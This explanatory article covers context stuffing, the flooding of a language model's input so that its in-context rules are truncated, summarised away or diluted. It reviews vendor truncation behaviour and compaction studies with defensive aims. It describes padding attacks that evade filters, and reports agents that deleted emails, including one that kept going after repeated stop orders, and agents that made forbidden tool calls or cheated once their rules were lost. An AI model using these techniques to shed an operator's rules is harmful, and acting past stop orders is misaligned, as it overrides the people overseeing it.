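# Context-window stuffing: how flooding and repeated text displace a language model's safety instructions, and how to detect it

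## What is a context window, and what does it mean to stuff it?

Context stuffing is an attack on applications that run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker adds large amounts of text, or repeated text, to what the model reads so that its safety or policy instructions drop out or lose their effect. This can work because many of the application's rules exist only as text and share a limited space with text from other sources.

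### Tokens and the window

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. In *The context window*, beperron estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can consider at once, including both the input and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory and contrasts it with the far larger body of text the model learned from. Unlike a working memory, however, the window keeps nothing between replies. The application sends the earlier conversation again with each new message, and the model starts afresh from that text.

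The leading commercial models of 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens for input, reasoning and output combined, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. A model's window may be smaller in some products. Claude Fable 5 has a million tokens for developers who connect to it directly, but 500,000 in Anthropic's paid chat apps, according to the company's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500 pages. Models people can download and run themselves may have much smaller windows. The smaller versions of Google's Gemma 4 have 128,000 tokens and the larger ones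 256,000, according to the primer *Gemma 4*.

Several kinds of text share the context window. The operator, the company or person who runs the application, usually places a system prompt before the conversation to tell the assistant what it is for and what it must refuse. The conversation history follows and grows with every message and reply. Many applications also insert retrieved documents. Google's *Long context* traces this technique to the small windows of earlier models. Developers could not fit all their material in, so their software searched it and inserted only the passages that looked relevant. An agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a web browser, also takes in descriptions of the tools and whatever they return, which may be an entire web page or log file. All of this counts towards the limit, as does the reasoning a model writes before it answers, although Anthropic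 normally removes old reasoning from later requests.

By the time the model processes this material, it is one sequence of tokens. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, describe a very simple form in which the operator writes a template with a gap, the software pastes the user's text into the gap, and the model receives the result as a single prompt. Chat systems today put special marker tokens between the operator's text and the user's, and developers train models to give the operator's text priority. This helps, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, the priority is only a learned tendency, and no part of the window is reserved for rules.

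### Rules in the weights and rules in the text

Some rules never enter that sequence. A developer can train a rule into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. OpenAI reports that it trained Astra to respect safety and security boundaries and deployed automated checks to block harmful responses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also separates model training from safeguards that operate while the model is running, with a heading for each.

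A shop's limit on refunds, by contrast, is an in-context rule, an instruction that exists only as text in the window. The shop writes the limit into its system prompt because no AI company is going to train it into a model that millions of other customers use.

Context stuffing can displace only in-context rules. Trained rules are stored in the weights, which stay the same throughout a conversation, and an automated check is a separate program outside the model's window. An in-context rule exists only in the input, so if the software leaves the sentence about the shop's refund limit out of the next request, the model has no limit to follow in its next reply. Long inputs can still lead a model to act against its training, because its behaviour depends on both its weights and its input, but they outweigh the training without removing it.

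### Four effects under one name

In the most literal form of context stuffing, adversaries flood a web page with so much text that the system prompt no longer fits in the model's context window. Cohen (2025) gives this definition in passing in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing*, a paper about automated attacks on browsers with a built-in AI agent. In wider use, the term covers four effects with different causes, which are easiest to tell apart in a single example.

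Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds by itself. Its instructions include the rule "never issue refunds above $100". A customer wants a $400 refund.

The effect in Cohen's definition is truncation. The customer pastes a dozen novels into the chat, the conversation outgrows the window, and the shop's software cuts the oldest text, which includes the instructions, to make the rest fit. The model receives only fiction and a request for $400, and the assistant pays. Whether the software would cut the oldest text first depends on its truncation settings, and some systems reject an overlong request instead.

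Rules can also get lost in compaction, when software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so that a long session can continue. Anthropic recommends this for conversations that regularly approach the context window's limit. For example, a supervisor at the shop might type the refund rule at the start of the session, making it part of the conversation history. After many pages of chatter from the customer, the summary might correctly include that a sofa arrived broken and that the assistant can issue refunds, but omit the $100 figure.

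Dilution weakens a rule without cutting any text. Suppose the rule stands at the top, word for word, followed by 400 pages of order records that the customer has uploaded, and all of it fits in the window. The assistant approves the $400 anyway, because one sentence among 400 pages has less influence on the reply than it would have in a short exchange. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for a general decline of this kind, in which the model's accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows. The term describes how well models use information in a long text. This makes it plausible that rules fade too, but separate tests would be needed to show that a prohibition fades in the same way as a fact.

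Finally, a long run of repeated text can disrupt a model's output even when it fills little of the window. The customer pastes one short phrase three thousand times and then asks for the refund. At five tokens a phrase, this comes to 15,000 tokens, less than two percent of a million-token window, so nothing needs to be cut and the amount of text alone does little to weaken the rule. The model may still produce unrelated text, or answer the request as if its instructions, including the refund limit, were not there.

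To find out which of these happened, an operator can start by checking the exact text that the software sent to the model. If the $100 rule is missing, truncation or compaction removed it, and the model made no mistake, since even a far more capable model could not have followed a rule that was missing from its input. If the rule is present, the problem is in how the model handled it, and other models may handle it differently. The effects can also occur together. For example, a phrase repeated for 2,000 pages adds both repetition and bulk, and it may also trigger truncation.

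### Who can do the stuffing

The obvious attacker is a user who types or pastes the text. Cohen distinguishes such direct attacks from indirect ones, in which an outsider plants text in something the model will process later. For an agent, this could be a web page, an email or a log file. The outsider needs no account with the shop and never interacts with the assistant. A browser agent that opens the page may read all of it, including code comments and hidden elements that human visitors don't see. Cohen considers features that summarise pages especially exposed for this reason.

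Stuffing the window is easier for a user than for an outsider, because users see the replies and can try again with more text. An outsider usually gets no feedback and has to guess how large the window is and how much of it is already full. The outsider also can't control where the software puts the page relative to the operator's rules. Both attackers control the length of their own text, the position of the filler within it, and whether the filler repeats.

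Neither of them has to write a malicious instruction. This distinguishes stuffing from prompt injection, which Schulhoff and colleagues define as overriding the original instructions in a prompt with special user input. The two often go together, and in Cohen's description the flood of text helps malicious commands on the same page succeed. But once the refund limit is gone, an ordinary request for $400 is enough, and it could come from an honest customer who doesn't know about the attack. A filter that searches the input for suspicious commands would find none, so it would have to detect the amount of text or the repetition instead.

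Stuffing costs the operator money even when it fails. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, and doubles that rate for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A single request that uses the full input allowance costs about $18 for the input alone. Schulhoff and colleagues call attacks meant to run up such bills "token wasting".

### From "context overflow" to the risk catalogues

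An earlier, related term, "context overflow", describes a different technique. It comes from HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three language models. Most of the ten challenges asked competitors to make a model abandon its assigned task, such as translation, and output one exact phrase. ChatGPT was a difficult target because it would produce the phrase and then keep writing, which did not count as a success. One team solved this by adding thousands of tokens to its prompt, which left room in the context window for a reply of only five tokens. ChatGPT produced the phrase and then ran out of space.

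So the padding limited the reply. The operator's rules stayed in the prompt throughout, and an explicit instruction from the attacker overrode them. It hardly mattered where the padding went, because only the total length counted. Schulhoff and colleagues write of appending the text, whereas Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024), Schulhoff's popular account, describes it as coming first. Position does matter to an attacker who wants to push a rule out of the window, because the software cuts text from a particular place.

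In the popular account, Schulhoff recalls a team that saw a rival leap up the leaderboard, found that the rival had used more than 4,000 tokens, and began to suspect that the length was what made the prompt work. The trick raised scores even though the organisers penalised long prompts. A successful prompt scored the difficulty of the challenge multiplied by a constant minus the number of tokens, and twice that if it had beaten ChatGPT. The paper gives the constant as 100,000 in the formula and 10,000 in the worked example, but with either figure a 4,000-token prompt that beat ChatGPT scored more than the shortest possible prompt against another model on the same challenge. Four thousand tokens was then enough to fill the context window, while Astra's window is about 250 times as large.

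Catalogues of AI risks now list attacks of this kind but define them differently. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy, which sorts risks into four categories by where they originate: input, inference (the running of the model), output, and non-technical. IBM classes "context overload attack" as an inference risk, in the group of prompt attacks. Its entry, *Context overload attack risk for AI*, describes the attack as overloading the prompt with excessive tokens, which "can predispose models to a vulnerable state". The only example is many-shot prompting, a long series of sample exchanges for the model to imitate. The entry doesn't mention rules leaving the context window, and sample exchanges presumably work through their content at least as much as through their length.

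The security company Pillar Security uses the other meaning, truncation, more or less as Cohen defines it. In its catalogue entry *Context-Window Overwrite/Manipulation*, the example is a user who submits a very long input to push the safety instructions out of the window, and its advice includes limiting input size and monitoring how many tokens each prompt uses. Bagehorn and colleagues explain that the Atlas attaches a public example to a risk when one is available. IBM's entry on context overload has none, and Pillar Security's example is hypothetical.

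## When does an overlong input push the rules out altogether?

If a conversation is too long for the context window, a separate program has to shorten or reject it before the model processes any of it. That program may be the shop's own application, a framework its developers built on, or software on the AI company's servers. Its settings determine whether pasting in a dozen novels removes the refund limit from the input or only produces an error message.

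### Refusing, cutting and choosing what to keep

The safest response to an overlong request is to refuse it. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* lists this as the default, so if the input exceeds the context window, the request fails and the model never runs. But honest users hit the limit too. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer with a short system prompt and short user messages reports getting the error "very frequently" and suspects that file searches or accumulated history filled the window. Errors like these give developers a reason to have overlong input cut automatically instead.

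When the input is too long, OpenAI's "auto" setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation, where an early rule would be, according to the current reference page. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, an older page for Java programmers, says instead that the setting drops items "in the middle of the conversation". That would keep a rule at the start but could remove one added halfway through. OpenAI now marks the setting as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it, and its guide *Conversation state* refers them to compaction. Other companies may handle "auto" differently. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*, part of a shared specification for interfaces of this type, defines it only as letting the service decide how to truncate.

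OpenAI doesn't specify in either description whether the system prompt counts as one of the items. It does make clear that rules sent in a separate field called "instructions" don't carry over when the next request continues the conversation by pointing to the previous response. A shop that uses this field has to send its refund limit with every request. If its developers overlook this, the model won't have the limit from its second reply onwards, however short the conversation.

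Actual behaviour can also differ from the documentation. In another forum thread, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, developers tested "auto" on GPT-5.2, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens. A single message of about 136,000 tokens shrank to 72,000. When they split text of the same length into two messages, all of it went through, which suggests an undocumented limit on single messages. The tests didn't establish which part of the message disappeared, but a shop that puts its rules and a long document into one message could lose the rules even when the input is well below the model's limit.

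Some software protects certain text and cuts from the rest. kani, a programming library for chat applications, always includes the system prompt and any messages the developer has marked, then fills the remaining space with the most recent messages (*Build the Chat Prompt*). Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a setting that splits retrieved documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the text fits. This setting never drops the last few messages, and the request fails if those messages and a single document don't fit together. If the shop keeps its refund policy among the retrieved documents, the policy stays in the prompt only if it ranks high enough.

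A program can also keep a fixed number of recent messages regardless of their length, so twenty one-word messages can remove an early rule just as twenty long ones can. OpenAI's older Assistants interface had this option, and developers in *How to replicate last_messages truncation from Assistants in Responses API?* miss it in the newer Responses API.

### Ollama's silent cut

Ollama is a popular program for running downloadable models on one's own computer. According to a comment in the source code of version 0.5.13, from early 2025, Ollama always keeps the system messages and the latest message when it truncates a chat. The code starts with the newest message and adds older ones as long as they fit alongside the system messages that precede them. In an ordinary long chat, this drops the oldest turns and keeps the system prompt.

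It fails when the chat consists of a system prompt and one enormous message. The code then treats the system prompt as the next older message and leaves it out because the two together exceed the window, so the model receives only the customer's text. If the enormous message comes later in the chat, the system prompt gets through this stage, but the total is still too long, so a second routine cuts it token by token. By default, this routine keeps a handful of tokens from the very start, discards the tokens after them, beginning with the system prompt, and keeps the end.

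This version also reserves no room for the reply when it checks whether the prompt fits. If the reply then fills the window, the software discards roughly the older half of the text, apart from the same few opening tokens, so the model can keep writing. This can remove the refund limit partway through a long answer.

The operator may never notice when Ollama drops old messages, because it returns no error and records the event only in a debug log that is normally off, according to *Silent Truncation*, a lesson from a FAUN.dev online course. The window also fills quickly, since its default size is 4,096 tokens, or about ten pages, according to Ollama's documentation.

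Newer versions of Ollama let developers choose to get an error instead of truncating the input. Ollama's *api* (2025) lists one setting that truncates the history before the model runs and another that shifts it when the conversation reaches the limit. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can use models running on Ollama, turns both off by default for local chats, according to its *Ollama advanced configuration*. Ollama then rejects overlong input, and OpenClaw either compacts the history and tries again or reports the failure. OpenClaw's developers checked this with Ollama 0.33.3 and warn that older versions may ignore the settings.

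### Amazon's "context window overflow"

AWS's *Context window overflow*, a post on the security blog of Amazon's cloud division, treats truncation as an attack and compares it to a buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. AWS describes the context window as a first-in, first-out buffer, where each new token pushes out the oldest once the buffer is full. In its example, the window holds 20 tokens, and the opening part of the system prompt takes up ten. The user's message is too long for the remaining space, so it pushes the system prompt out from the front, and the reply then pushes out more text. The model ends up following an instruction from the user's message.

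This describes some software, including Ollama's shifting during a reply, but not context windows in general. By default, OpenAI would have returned an error. AWS's two longer demonstrations are also weak evidence. In one, a user pads a message with unrelated error logs and ends it with a false statement about an Amazon product, which the model repeats. In the other, the user repeats a short string 10,000 times and asks for other users' names, and the model lists people such as John Doe and Jane Smith. AWS presents these as sensitive data, but they look like placeholders. AWS doesn't name the model or show that the system prompt had left the window, so the model might have given the same replies with its instructions in place.

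AWS notes that applications often set limits well below the model's own, so a large window doesn't rule out overflow. It recommends counting the system prompt, retrieved documents and expected reply towards the limit. It also recommends measuring the input after converting it to tokens, since an attacker can raise the token count by replacing spaces with underscores. Error messages shouldn't reveal the window size or the system prompt, because that could help an attacker work out how much filler to send.

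### How much text does it take?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, gives a formula for the space that is actually available:

effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved reply

The fixed overhead is the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the final request. The space reserved for the reply has to fit the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on a model with a window of 128,000 tokens. The overhead takes 10,000 and the shop reserves 8,000 for the reply, so the effective budget is 110,000. The supervisor's opening message, which contains the refund limit, and the conversation after it take another 10,000. That leaves 100,000 tokens, or about 250 pages, for text the customer pastes. The customer pastes it over several messages, then sends a short one asking for a $400 refund.

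| What the software does with overlong input | When the refund limit disappears |
|---|---|
| Refuses the request | Never. Above 100,000 pasted tokens, the customer gets an error |
| Drops the oldest items | Just above 100,000 tokens, since the limit is in the oldest item |
| Drops items from the middle | At no length, provided the software always keeps the first item |
| Keeps system messages and drops the oldest of the rest | Just above 100,000 tokens, or at no length if the shop moves the limit into the system prompt |
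| Keeps the last 20 messages | After 20 more messages, whatever their length |

The threshold depends mostly on the size of the context window. Astra accepts 922,000 tokens of input, so the same overhead and conversation would leave 902,000 for pasted text, or more than 2,200 pages. Few people would paste that much into a chat box, but a log file can easily be that long. With Ollama's default window, an assistant with 1,500 tokens of overhead and 500 reserved for the reply has room for only about five pages of conversation.

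### Replaying recorded conversations

Santos-Grueiro measured how often rules survive in agent software as the input grows. Fullness is measured by pressure (ρ), the amount of conversation and other data divided by the space left for it after room is set aside for the rules. When ρ is above 1, the data no longer fits.

The first test was an audit of 25 artificial histories, modelled on five kinds of agent software. Every rule survived below the limit. Simple truncation failed to preserve the rules in 7 of 10 cases of moderate overflow and in all 10 cases of severe overflow, and a running summary did equally badly. Each kind of software's original methods failed in 3 of 10 moderate and 4 of 10 severe cases. Methods that set rules apart from ordinary text, such as pinning, preserved them in all 25. In a separate recording of a document review, truncation lost a rule at only 1.3 percent over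 the limit (a pressure of 1.013).

For the second test, Santos-Grueiro took real histories of 90 customer-service tasks run with AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, and five programming tasks run with the coding agent OpenHands. Without running a model, Santos-Grueiro calculated from the recorded lengths what each system would keep at pressures from 0.5 to 3 if a rule stood either in the protected system prompt or in an early message. The table gives the share of cases in which the rule survived.

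| Software and method | Place of the rule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | system prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | early message | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, first and last messages | early message | 43% | 26% | 15% | 0% |
| AutoGen, recent messages only | early message | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| OpenHands, rolling history | system prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
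| OpenHands, rolling history | early message | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the same software and history, the rule always survived in one position and never survived in another. AutoGen often lost an early message even when the data took up only half its space, so the thresholds in the shop example are best cases for a rule in the history. Two other settings kept the rule at every pressure, but only by exceeding the budget, and a service with a fixed limit would refuse or cut such an input.

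However, the recorded conversations never came close to overflowing on their own. The highest pressure was 0.044 in the AutoGen histories and 0.113 in the OpenHands histories, so even the fullest would have needed about nine times as much data to overflow. Santos-Grueiro raised the pressure artificially and warns that the results don't show how often deployed agents overflow or how often developers keep rules in the history. Very long conversations could still overflow without an attacker. In the forum thread *Conversations API*, for example, a developer describes keeping a single conversation per user indefinitely and worries that it will grow until it fills the window.

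### Does the model misbehave once the rule is gone?

In Santos-Grueiro's main test of whether losing a rule leads to unsafe actions, none of the 90 runs across five models produced an unsafe action proposal. The models had access to tools that could do something forbidden, but the final request was neutral, such as to finish a task, and never asked for the forbidden action. Truncation removed or damaged the rule in all 20 runs meant to lose it. Across the 90 runs, the models completed the task safely in 60, gave badly formatted answers in 21 and refused unnecessarily in 9.

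This is good evidence that a missing rule doesn't automatically lead to a violation, but weaker evidence that violations are rare, because only 20 runs lacked an intact rule. Even if those runs were independent, zero violations in 20 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the rules in all 90 runs. A model might well guess that it shouldn't reveal a secret or delete a backup, but it couldn't work out a shop's $100 refund limit from a tool description that only mentions approval. The test may therefore understate the risk for arbitrary business rules.

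A smaller comparison in the paper's appendix did find violations. In a document-export task, again after a neutral request, the models disclosed forbidden information in 4 of 24 runs without the rule and in none of 24 with it. In a cloud administration task, there was one violation without the rule and none with it. When the final request conflicted with the rule, violations without the rule rose to 7 in the document task and 4 in the cloud task, and there were still none with it. Santos-Grueiro doesn't treat this as proof that losing the rule caused the violations, because the two groups of runs used different methods to assemble the text. Still, the most likely explanation is that a missing rule sometimes changes what a model does, depending on how much of the rule it can infer from the remaining text.

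### Keeping the rules in the window

Protected placement, or pinning, is the first step in preventing truncation of the rules. The software stores the rules outside the conversation history and inserts them word for word into every request. It also reserves part of the token budget for them before adding anything else, so pasted text and web pages can fill only the remaining space and cannot push out the refund limit.

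Before each call to the model, the software should also check that all the applicable rules fit into their reserved space, and stop if they don't, which engineers call failing closed. Santos-Grueiro tested this in 48 cases with little space for rules. Pinning without a check sent the model an incomplete set of rules in 25 of them, with no warning, and a variant with some extra space still did so in 20. Adding the check to pinning turned all 25 into refusals. Including every rule the operator had ever written caused refusals in all 48 cases, although the relevant rules alone would have fitted in 23. Santos-Grueiro's more elaborate design, ControlCapsule, had no measured advantage over these simpler methods with the check.

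After a refusal, the software can still split the task into smaller parts, ask for more space or pass it to a person. But an outsider who can't remove the rules might still stop an agent from working by planting an enormous web page that triggers a refusal. To prevent this, the software can shorten the page and refuse only when the rules themselves don't fit. It should do the same with any single oversized message, the case in which Ollama's protection failed.

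Pinning ensures that the model receives the rule, but not that it follows it. In a supplementary test with three small models, about 40 percent of runs with pinned rules still produced an unsafe proposal. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends a separate check on each action before it takes effect. The shop could program its payment system to reject any refund above $100, so truncation could not cost it $400. This works for rules a program can check, such as limits on the amount or recipient. A rule that calls for judgement, such as when to believe a customer's story about a broken sofa, still has to reach the model as text.

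## How can rules vanish when an agent summarises its own history?

A rule survives compaction only if a language model includes it in the summary. The model may keep a rule in one run and omit it in the next, whereas with truncation an operator can calculate from the text lengths when a rule will drop out.

### From a long history to a short summary

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains how Pi, a coding agent, summarises its history. At the end of each turn, Pi checks how full the context window is. If it is nearly full, Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens, usually 5 to 20 turns, word for word. It sends everything older to a model in a separate request with a different system prompt, written for summarising instead of coding. The request specifies sections on the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions. Pi then continues with its usual system prompt and tool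 descriptions, the summary and the recent turns. The summariser can be a different model from the one doing the work.

OpenClaw, the agent mentioned in connection with Ollama, also compacts by default. Its documentation page *Compaction* says that the full history stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it. OpenAI's compaction service instead returns all the user messages followed by a single item for the rest, according to OpenAI's *Compact a response*. A refund limit that the shop's supervisor typed into the chat would survive this, as would the dozen novels that the customer pasted, but a limit that the assistant had read in a policy document might be lost.

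Systems also differ in when they start compacting. Most coding agents compact when the window is 90 to 95 percent full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Inspect, the model-testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses 90 percent by default. But *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking agents' summaries, reports that many agents compact well before the window is full, because models get less accurate as the text grows. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, cites practitioners who compact at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, about 50 pages of text would trigger compaction, however large the model's window.

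### Why summaries leave rules out

Earendil compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next. In the shop, the broken sofa and the customer's request belong in that briefing, but the $100 limit may have come up only once, two hundred pages earlier, and nothing since then has depended on it. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary picks out what it needs to continue the task. This can leave out the rules, which the model needs to do the task correctly but not to keep going.

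This is a hypothesis, but it fits what happens in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues studied 44 sessions between programmers and a coding agent, using a language model to list 269 requirements that the users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them. It lost only 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of the limits on what the agent could do or change. An agent can often recover a lost product requirement from the files it has already written, but those files usually contain no trace of a prohibition.

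Telling the summariser to keep the rules doesn't solve the problem. In another test, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. The rules were in the first user message, and the summariser was explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary still left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a rule that has been left out rarely returns.

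In this test, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary and never left out all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 and omitted all three in 80 percent of its summaries. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so these results don't show that losing the rules made them cheat. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it.

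Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted standing user instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, then shortened the conversations with several compaction methods, which kept only 17 percent of the instructions on average. GPT-5.4 mini, which they tested on longer conversations, kept between 7 and 98 percent, depending on the kind of conversation and the summary prompt. Most of the other summarisers were smaller, downloadable models, and many of the conversations were separate chats joined together, which probably helps explain why the result is so far below the 81 percent in real coding sessions. Still, when Wang and colleagues used constraints already present in real programming tasks, no method kept more than 29 percent.

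Conversation length greatly affected how many instructions survived. The best summarisers kept about 90 percent of the instructions in agent conversations of 10,000 tokens, and the share fell steadily as the conversations grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer conversations left less room for each instruction. Instructions near the end usually survived more often than those at the start, and marking one as important helped a little. An attacker who pads a conversation may therefore both trigger compaction and make an early rule less likely to survive it.

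### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of a rule apparently lost in compaction involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost the instruction in the process.

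The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. Screenshots show Yue telling it to stop three times in three minutes while it carried on. Yue then ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down. Accounts of the damage vary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of deleted emails. A conference speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

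The explanation comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database attributes it to her. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* suggests the episode may not have been real. If the account is right, compaction explains why the agent started deleting but probably not why it continued, since the orders to stop were only minutes old. OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, but it apparently works only when the word "stop" is sent on its own, and the screenshots don't show such a message.

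The lost instruction was only in the chat. The agent later added it to a memory file, whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The text that filled the context came from ordinary emails, and anyone who knows an address can send more.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a different agent, which ran on OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b and could list, read and delete emails in a test mailbox. The agent had the same kind of instruction not to act without approval. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with Pi's summary prompt, and the agent received a scripted message such as "continue". The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it did so afterwards in 30 of them.

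The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 sessions in which the agent deleted emails. The agent therefore deleted emails in 37 percent of the sessions where the instruction was lost and 8 percent of those where it was kept. The message to continue was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13 of 100. One likely reason some deletions remained is that a summary can also change the task. In one session, a request for suggestions had become a plan to delete promotional email and spam.

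### Nine tasks and seven models

Chen tests in the most detail whether losing a rule in compaction leads to forbidden actions. Each session starts with a rule in the conversation, continues with harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. Santos-Grueiro found no violations in the main runs, but that test ended with a neutral request, so Chen's is harder. The agent must respond with a single tool call, which the software records but does not run. A program then checks what the call would have done, for example whether it would have sent an email to an address outside the company.

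Five of the nine tasks involve company policies that a model couldn't know without being told, and the other four involve safety norms that models often follow anyway. The table shows how much compaction raised the share of sessions with a violation, averaged over seven models.

| What the rule forbids | Type of rule | Rise in violations, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email outside the company | company policy | 62 |
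| Writing emails in a language other than English | company policy | 67 |
| Sending a status report by email | company policy | 43 |
| Running database commands outside the approved region | company policy | 33 |
| Making a purchase above $100 | company policy | 43 |
| Deleting data from a live database | safety norm | 14 |
| Reading a secret login key | safety norm | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | safety norm | 0 |
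| Switching off security logs | safety norm | 0 |

On average, violations rose by 50 points for company policies and 6 for safety norms. Training can still stop a model from disclosing a social security number when the written rule is gone, but not from exceeding a company's spending limit. A safety test that covers only safety norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

Chen ran every task three times with each model under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it. After a single compaction, models broke it in 30 percent of sessions, compared with 47 percent when the conversation had never contained the rule. Compaction therefore undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. The next table gives the share of sessions with a violation, with the results of two attacks in the last two columns.

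| Model | No rule | Compaction | Compaction with added bulk | Compaction with text aimed at the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% | 48% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% | 19% | 0% |
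| All models | 47% | 30% | 26% | 28% |

Each model's figure comes from only 27 sessions, so the smaller differences mean little. DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden request look like normal unfinished work, but the gap is only six sessions for DeepSeek and three for Kimi. The overall effect is much more certain. In a larger run with five of the models, the rise was 37 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 43.

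To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had another language model check whether the compacted text still contained the rule. The check covered five models, with and without the attacks. None of the 90 sessions in which the rule survived contained a violation, compared with 38 percent of the 315 in which the summary dropped it. Chen is the paper's only author, so it helps that a separate team found the same pattern.

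In a direct test, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the whole 5,900-token conversation. It broke the rule in 60 percent of sessions when it had a summary that left the rule out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. The violations therefore came from the missing rule, not from the length of the conversation or from summarising itself.

This applies to rules in the part of the conversation that the software compacts. When Chen moved the company policies into a system message that compaction left alone, violations didn't rise, but they rose by 50 points when the policy was a user's instruction, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool.

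### Who writes the summary, and how

After compaction, an agent's safety may depend on the model that wrote the summary, which can be different from the model acting on it. Chen had three models write summaries for themselves and for each other, then measured how often the acting model broke a company policy.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
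| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's summaries kept violations low for every model, but when GLM worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the policy in about half the sessions. The summariser clearly matters a great deal, though the exact numbers are rough because each comes from 15 sessions. The acting model also matters, since violation rates with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33 to 93 percent across models. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that the summariser drives the failure and the agent doesn't. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries, as Pi allows, should test again whether the agent follows its rules.

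The length of the summary also matters. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 percent to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 percent to 28 percent. The main test used deliberately short summaries, so its 30 percent figure probably overstates the effect of a single, longer summary. But long sessions go through compaction many times, and in a separate test violations reached 78 percent after four rounds.

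Chen also compared four ways of shortening the history. Keeping only recent messages led to violations in 38 percent of sessions, summarising in several layers in 36 percent, and writing a single summary in 26 percent. Keeping the beginning and end of the history led to no violations, because the rule was at the beginning.

The problem also appeared in software that developers use to build agents. In LangGraph, an agent framework, violations with DeepSeek rose from zero to 65 percent after summarisation. With the summariser from LangMem, a related memory library, they reached 95 percent for DeepSeek and 70 percent for GLM, which had no violations after ordinary compaction in the main test. A component of AutoGen that keeps only recent messages dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 sessions, although this is truncation rather than summarisation. Each test had only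 20 sessions per model. The results show that the effect isn't limited to Chen's own software, but they don't show how common it is among people who use these tools.

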